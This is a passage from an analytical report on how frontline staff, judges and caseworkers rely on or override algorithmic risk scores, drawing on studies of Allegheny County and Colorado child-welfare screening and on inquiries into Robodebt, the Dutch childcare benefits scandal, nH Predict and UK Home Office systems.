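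The results are less encouraging for scores that were too high, which could lead to commission errors. Below the top band of scores, screeners sent overestimated referrals for investigation about as often as correctly scored referrals showing the same number. In the top band, they were more likely to reject a referral when its mandatory label was wrong. They screened in 66% of all referrals with the label, but 57% of those that should not have had it.

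That 57% is not a rate of over-reliance. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct data, so a removal score shown as 18 was an error if it should have been 17. Many of these families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller had reported. The number of these families that screeners would have investigated without the label is also unclear.

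Staff did not have to notice a fault to get these results. A screener who read the family's history herself and gave the score only some weight would have corrected for many false zeros. The county's procedure made this likely, because screeners entered all the information about a referral before the score appeared, and a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average from first questions to finished report. Few of the workers in earlier examples had that much time.

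### Experienced and newer screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped, because many screeners had learned to interpret the raw records before the tool existed. They asked whether people hired later would do as well, and suggested the answer could show whether new staff needed training in using other sources of information.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, followed this up with data on 76 screeners and about 28,700 referrals. Eleven were senior screeners, who had worked on the hotline before and after the launch, and 16 were junior screeners, who had started afterwards. Most of the other 49 were temporary staff. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. Senior screeners investigated more families at almost every score, even after adjustment for case details.

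But the study found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the fault. It included only 27 regular screeners, so it could have missed a real difference. It also examined patterns in decisions, not their quality, so the newer staff's closer agreement with the score may have been an improvement, a loss of judgment or neither.

Before the launch, all the county's full-time and occasional screeners attended a three-hour training session on what predictive risk modeling is, how the county's model was built and how well it predicted. The session resembled the first half of many AI literacy courses, which teaches how AI works. Comparing the senior screeners, who were there at the time, with the junior ones, who arrived later, can't isolate the effect of the training, because the senior screeners had also spent years making these decisions without a score.

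### How screeners learned the tool's limits

Staff seem to have retained little from the training session. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors when the tool had been in use for about five years. Seven of the 13 had at some point done their job without it. Several remembered surface-level training in how to run the tool and view the score, but few recalled being told which facts went into the score, and one screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked.

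The county had published detailed documentation on the web but told staff little about how the tool worked. This was partly deliberate, because the tool's designers and administrators worried that screeners who understood the model might adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

Staff taught themselves instead, by betting on scores before they appeared and discussing surprising ones with colleagues. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's record affected the score. Staff learned, for example, that families reported many times tended to get high scores. Knowing this helped when separated parents kept reporting each other.

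These games quickly showed workers whether they had guessed the tool's score, but didn't help them recognize commission errors, which are cases of following wrong advice. A screener who correctly guesses a score of 17 learns to predict the tool, but not whether 17 was right for that family, and she may never find out if nobody investigates. Workers' guesses were often accurate, though scores still surprised them.

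Staff did know the details of the cases, and in two referrals they had a specific fact that the system lacked, as Adam Hart did with the dialysis catheter. In one, the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff knew this, saw no other immediate danger and overrode the score. In the other, the score was low, but staff sent the referral for investigation because the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative whom the score did not account for.

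Pressure from the organization also affected how much workers relied on the tool. Kawakami and colleagues treat this pressure as separate from trust. The county's rule on high scores could create such pressure, because a supervisor who wanted to close a referral with a score of 18 or more had to go through an override process, while agreeing to investigate took no extra step. If she doubted the score but approved the investigation to avoid that process, she would be deferring under pressure, and the county would record her decision as agreement.

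However, the rule cannot explain why screeners corrected low scores more often than high ones. They discounted inflated scores only in the top band, where doing so could require approval, and not in the lower bands, where no approval was needed. A more likely reason is that screeners feared leaving a child in danger, which would make them look harder for risks the score had missed than for risks it had exaggerated.

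### Training for critical use

In child protection, a trainer often cannot say which answer was right. The algorithm's score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, while the screener has to decide whether an investigation is justified now. *Training Towards Critical Use* points out that the usual measure of appropriate reliance, which compares each decision with a known answer, does not work in this setting.

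In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose teaching critical use, the ability to weigh a prediction against one's own knowledge that the model lacks. Trainees would work quickly through many practice cases, each with a score and a written account of the allegations. In the group's randomized online experiment, novices who practised this way came to disagree with the tool in patterns similar to those of experienced screeners, and they cited details from the written accounts when explaining their decisions.

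This is some of the most relevant evidence on how to train frontline staff to use a risk score, because participants practised the judgment those staff have to make. But people who disagree with a tool in the way experienced workers do can still be wrong, and experienced workers in Allegheny let many inflated scores stand. The participants were also not hotline staff with a supervisor and an override process.

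The same research group had begun to design training materials with the county's workers. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how workers helped to decide what a course should teach and how to measure whether they had learned it. Their involvement makes sense, since writing the practice cases requires their knowledge of feuding parents and jailed fathers.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

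*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial of a similar score in a large Colorado county, where staff knew the score's inputs and were free to disregard it. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen set of households and no score for the rest.

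Each team had about five workers, drawn from a pool of about 170. Training before the trial used examples to show workers why they must not decide on the score alone. State law required an investigation if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, even though a child with no history might get a low score. A child with a long history would probably get a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation was not abuse or neglect under the law. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score, but doing so was voluntary, and no score triggered an investigation. Someone read the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked at the score, and the team then talked until everyone agreed.

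Children whose teams could see the score had fewer signs of harm in their hospital records. Admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that threshold (p = 0.046). The tool's developer helps to lead the research program that includes the trial, although the hospital data came from outside the child-protection agency.

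Workers investigated about the same share of families as before, around 30%, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, so they did not get these results by following the score. They seem to have chosen better within each level of risk. Investigators found injuries in 6% of the children they visited when teams had no score, and in about 11% when teams had one. Siblings, custody and recent changes in the family also came up more often in the meeting notes when the score was available. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation.

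They also estimated what would have happened if the score had made the decisions. Even on assumptions that favored the algorithm, children would have fared no better than under teams with access to it. The children with the top score of 20 are the most informative for an agency considering mandatory investigation of high scores. Among those whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool and about 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with the tool had already found most of the dangerous cases that a mandatory rule would have caught.

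The trial does not measure over-reliance, because the tool predicted removals and never recommended an action that could be right or wrong. It also cannot show what the training achieved, because the same trained workers decided with the score for some families and without it for others. The comparison gives the effect of the score among workers who had already learned not to follow it blindly. An untrained team might have followed high scores mechanically, or it might have done just as well.

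At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors still remembered that the tool only summarized a family's history. In Allegheny, most staff knew very little about what their tool relied on. This difference suggests that people are more likely to remember a short lesson on what a score leaves out when they use it in every meeting, though the Colorado team was also told more at the start.

### Judges and risk scores

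Judges have more freedom than hotline screeners to depart from a score, and they don't need anyone's approval to do so. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that the lowest-risk offenders could be spared prison. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but often departed from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no overall fall in incarceration.

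Simulations suggested that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. The tool rated young people as higher risk because they reoffend more often, while judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who rejects a high score for a 19-year-old may fully accept the prediction and still think prison would be wrong. Counting that override as under-reliance would confuse a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing with a factual mistake, and a course on how the algorithm works would not resolve that disagreement.

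Other departures from algorithmic advice are harder to defend. Cheng and Chouldechova summarize research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where an algorithm's rating came with a recommended default. Judges overrode the recommendation to release defendants without a cash payment more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. By contrast, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that screeners' decisions in Allegheny County were less unequal than the tool's scores alone would have been. Rittenhouse (2026) finds that introducing the tool also reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening and in removal from home. These findings can both be true because the first compares the workers with the algorithm and the second compares them with their own earlier decisions. The experiments with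 Dutch civil servants looked for the kind of selective adherence seen in Kentucky and did not find it.

In Maryland, people miscalculated some of the sentences that guidelines recommended, which gives a rare look at known errors in court. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offenses. Allegheny's screeners showed the opposite pattern, correcting low scores more than high ones. A single rate of over-reliance would hide which kind of error each group was more likely to follow. Trainers could use records like these to choose practice cases, giving screeners more inflated scores and judges more recommendations that are too lenient.

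### Why these records cannot isolate a course

Staff resisted wrong or incomplete scores best when they could see other evidence and had permission to act on it. The evidence that experience helps is weaker, since senior screeners followed the score less closely but did not measurably handle the fault better. Employers who hope veteran staff will catch an AI system's mistakes would remove much of what protected families in Allegheny if they showed those staff only the system's summary.

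Training varied too little in these places for anyone to measure its effect. Allegheny County trained its whole hotline staff just before the tool arrived, so comparing decisions before and after the launch would not separate the effect of the training from the effects of the score and the mandatory label. Grimon and Mills randomized families rather than workers. Stevenson and Doleac studied the effect of giving judges a score rather than teaching them about it.

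A trial of training in these agencies would have to assign whole offices instead of individuals, because untrained workers would soon learn from their trained colleagues. Colorado's teams changed from day to day, and Allegheny's screeners discussed scores across an open room. Researchers could not plant false scores in live reports of child abuse the way they did in the physicians' written cases, but they could test staff on closed cases with altered scores. To study live decisions, they would have to wait for the next fault in an algorithm. An agency could prepare for that by keeping every score its staff saw and recording who had taken which course and when.

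## Official inquiries and case reports of institutional pressure

Override logs record what staff decided but rarely what they told their managers beforehand. Inquiries, regulators and journalists have recovered some of this information from testimony, disclosed documents and leaked messages. Five cases from Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain help show what staff knew, what consequences they faced for disagreeing, who could have stopped each system and whether training would have helped. The evidence ranges from formal findings to untested allegations.

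### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from tax office data, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost her job and then correctly claimed benefits for the next six. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was out of work.

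Previously, a mismatch of this kind only prompted a review. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year and asked the recipient, and if necessary the employer, for details before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax data without confirmation from either, so at first frontline staff often had no recommendation to accept or reject. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the commission he could find no rationale for how the debts arose; the explanation that the debt team used to provide was missing.

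Some staff saw the problem early. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about a proposal that was going forward without testing. In January 2017 the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff that there had been no changes to how it assessed income or calculated debts. Colleen Taylor, who worked for Centrelink, the department's welfare agency, knew this was wrong. She wrote back to tell Campbell she was being misled, according to the Canberra Times. The commission later described Taylor as "absolutely correct in the points she made", the Goulburn Post reports.

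Bannister reports that other employees who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended. Other consequences of disagreeing are harder to establish. A former compliance officer, testifying under a pseudonym, described a "total obsession" with performance indicators and said that staff with concerns effectively got the message to shut up. The CPSU, a public service union, claims that frontline workers also faced threats. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions in which staff claimed that they and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. These accounts are consistent with each other, but they are claims, and some come from people whom nobody outside the commission can identify.

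The formal findings blamed senior officials, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame falls on the operator. The New Daily (2024) reports that Gordon de Brouwer, the public service commissioner, found 12 breaches by Campbell, including failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme. He also found that she caused income averaging to resume in August 2017, seven months after Taylor's email, when she knew or ought to have known that the resulting debts might be inaccurate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee.

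Unlike the department's leaders and ministers, Taylor and Baker could not have stopped the scheme. The Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020. By then it had harmed more than 500,000 people, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

A course on automation bias would have taught Taylor little, since she had already found the error. Training might have helped more of her colleagues recognize it, and a larger number of complaints might have been harder to dismiss, but the people receiving them still had the power to do so. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) reflects this in its recommendations. It recommended that the agency consult frontline staff on new programs, give them a way to send feedback that managers would have to review, and make senior executives spend time in frontline jobs. It also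 recommended training, including for government lawyers on their duty to remain independent, but none of its 57 recommendations was specifically for training in how to spot automated errors.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a risk model helped select which families the tax office investigated, but the law and the office's managers determined what happened to them next. Many accounts of the scandal don't distinguish between these two stages, which makes it look as if better training for the model's users could have prevented it.

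*Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes three unlawful uses of nationality data in the administration of childcare benefit, which the authority says about 583,000 households receive. The tax office kept records of dual nationality that it did not need, and some 1.4 million people were still registered as dual nationals in May 2018. It also processed applicants' nationality to combat organized fraud. The third use, the only one that involved a decision aid, was to include whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in a system that automatically marked certain applications as risky.

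The government accepted these findings. In a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the state secretary for finance recalled having endorsed the authority's conclusions. The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over the benefits scandal. A further fine of €3.7 million, described in Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), was for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, not the risk model.

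A risk flag could get a family investigated, but the amount they had to repay was based on a harsh reading of the law. If parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, the tax office could reclaim the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

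Management at the tax office made things worse. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, advised in an internal memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but the office did not act on this. According to NL Times, the data protection authority asked the same year whether the office registered second nationalities and used them to select people for checks, and the office denied it. Outsiders had already noticed that half of the parents at a daycare center in Almere had lost their benefit, and that almost all of them were of foreign origin. A parliamentary inquiry later found institutional bias and concluded that officials had hidden information or misled parliament.

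Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the inquiry also found that algorithms played a key part. The law can still be to blame, because a model that singles out foreigners for checks exposes more of them to an unfair penalty. Training could have helped with the selection if officials had been able to see that nationality was raising the scores, but it could not have reduced the penalty. An official who ignored the flag, read the file with an open mind and found €200 missing would still have had to demand the whole €10,000.

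### nH Predict

NaviHealth, an American company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed software called nH Predict. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that cover older and disabled people under a public program, have used its predictions to manage that care.

Ross and Herman, reporters for the medical news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The software predicted that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Two days before her insurer refused further payment, a NaviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she had recovered enough to leave. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself. More than a year later, a judge ruled that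 the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment. The ruling does not establish whether the medical director believed the prediction or felt obliged to follow it.

The evidence of pressure on staff comes from internal company communications that STAT (2023) obtained. In 2021, employees complained that senior people were "slapping down" attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of these cases involved patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections. "It's still happening," one employee wrote. These messages are better evidence than later recollections because employees wrote them at the time, but they give only one side of a dispute about patients whose full records are not public.

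Former employees also said that after the takeover the company shifted its focus from helping patients to performance metrics. Journalists reported later in 2023 that managers had told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. If the 1% target applied to the total for a case manager with 100 patients, each predicted to stay 16.6 days, she could exceed the combined prediction of 1,660 days by only 16.6 days. One patient who needed three extra weeks, as Walter did, would put her over the target unless others left early. In the override model, such a target increases the penalty for every departure from the prediction, including the correct ones.

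UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions but is a guide that helps families and providers plan a patient's care. It says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This could accurately describe the formal procedure even if the reported target is real. A case manager may be formally allowed to depart from the prediction while her performance review gives her a strong reason to follow it.

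Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed and dismissed the others. He did not decide whether the families' allegations were true.

The best-known allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal their denials. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could have been mostly right or mostly wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but many sick people with strong cases never do.

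If their complaints are accurate, the employees had already noticed that particular patients were too ill to leave and had asked for longer stays, so more training on the limits of algorithms would have made little difference to them. Training might have done more for the people who refused those requests, but only if they refused because they trusted the prediction. If they refused in order to meet a target, the target would have had to change.

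### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to case records and recommends the next enforcement action, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. A caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained redacted training guides for the tool and filed a complaint with the data protection regulator in August 2025. In its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), the group argues that the design nudges caseworkers toward agreement. The table, based mainly on that submission, shows how the two choices differ under the rules for preparing removals.

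| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None | A reason from a menu, with optional comments |
| Time allowed to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days |
| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework system, according to the Home Office | Update other records so that the tool does not recommend the person again |

On the first row, the documents support Privacy International's account that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. How much this affects their decisions is unknown. Choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds, but updating other records may take longer. If a rejection took two minutes more than an acceptance, a caseworker who doubted 30 recommendations a day would need an extra hour to reject them all.

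The guides give a sensible reason for the rule. Explanations for rejections help the department find faults in the rules or data. But a caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation leaves no explanation, so the department learns less about commission errors than about the errors its staff catch. The time limits may exist because accepted cases have to move on, but they leave less time to reverse a wrong acceptance, which could harm the person concerned more than a wrong rejection.

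In an earlier dispute over releasing the guides, the Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate, and that it has no targets for how many they accept or reject, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024). It added that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger the action, because someone must still enter it in the main system. The commissioner accepted this explanation of how the tool works, but he was applying freedom of information law and did not decide whether the human review was adequate under data protection law. Responding to another campaign group's criticism of such tools, the Home Office said that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

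If the department is right that there are no targets, IPIC differs in an important way from the reports about NaviHealth. The published documents also contain no messages from caseworkers who doubted a recommendation and followed it anyway. IPIC's design could therefore encourage deference, but there is no evidence that it has. The guides already include instructions for caseworkers to consult the case records before deciding, which is what they would learn in a course on automation bias. The department could check whether they do this by giving them test cases with planted errors, and by requiring a randomly chosen half of the staff to give a short reason when they accept a recommendation.

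### Border officers who could report errors

Staff objections have led to large corrections in another Home Office system. In October 2024 the department replaced its border watchlist platform with one called Helios. A dedicated team had previously corrected wrong records in real time, but under Helios only the agency that owned a record could correct it, and officers had no proper way to tell that agency about a mistake. An officer could know a record was wrong and still have to deal with its consequences, which might include detaining a traveler for extra checks.

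According to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office, staff sent 87 correction requests in the first ten days to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify whose record was wrong. It also acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how.

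In October 2025, a year after the launch, the Home Office introduced a temporary online form that let officers identify cases by reference number, as Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* explains. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. If each incident concerned one record, more than three quarters of the reports led to a removal, so most of the officers' objections were right.

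The officers did not stop Helios, and a watchlist entry is easier to check than a prediction. The regulator was also investigating, which may have made the department more willing to act. Even so, comparing the two periods is informative because the work stayed the same. Officers had noticed errors from the first days, but this led to large-scale corrections only once they had a form that reached someone with the authority to change the records. Training was part of the remedy, since some officers had not known how to report a mistake, but during the first year there was no effective procedure to teach them.

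### Failures attract inquiries

Case reports are a poor guide to how often organizations ignore their staff, because inquiries usually follow a failure. Suppose employees at 100 agencies object to serious errors in an automated system. Managers at 90 agencies correct the errors, and nobody outside hears about it. Managers at the other ten ignore the objections, and five of those agencies later face an inquiry. All five reports would describe ignored employees, although managers had listened at 90% of the agencies.

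Hindsight is a further difficulty. Investigators look for warnings after a system has failed, when they can tell which were correct. The managers who received those warnings may also have received mistaken ones, including complaints about systems that went on to work well. Witnesses, too, have reasons to remember their doubts as stronger than they were. Taylor's email and the NaviHealth messages are stronger evidence than most later testimony because they were written before anyone knew the outcome.

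The cases cannot show how many wrong decisions training would have prevented, because none has an untrained comparison group or even a clear record of which staff had taken which course. They also overrepresent employees who noticed an error but deferred under pressure, since those who never noticed one would have raised no objection for an inquiry to find. Many Robodebt staff may have trusted the scheme's figures, and training could have mattered more for them than for Taylor.

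But one well-documented case is enough to show that informed staff don't always prevent harm. Taylor understood the mistake and explained it in writing to the head of her department, yet income averaging resumed seven months later. An employer can check for the same weakness before a scandal by having a staff member report a known error and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who can correct it.
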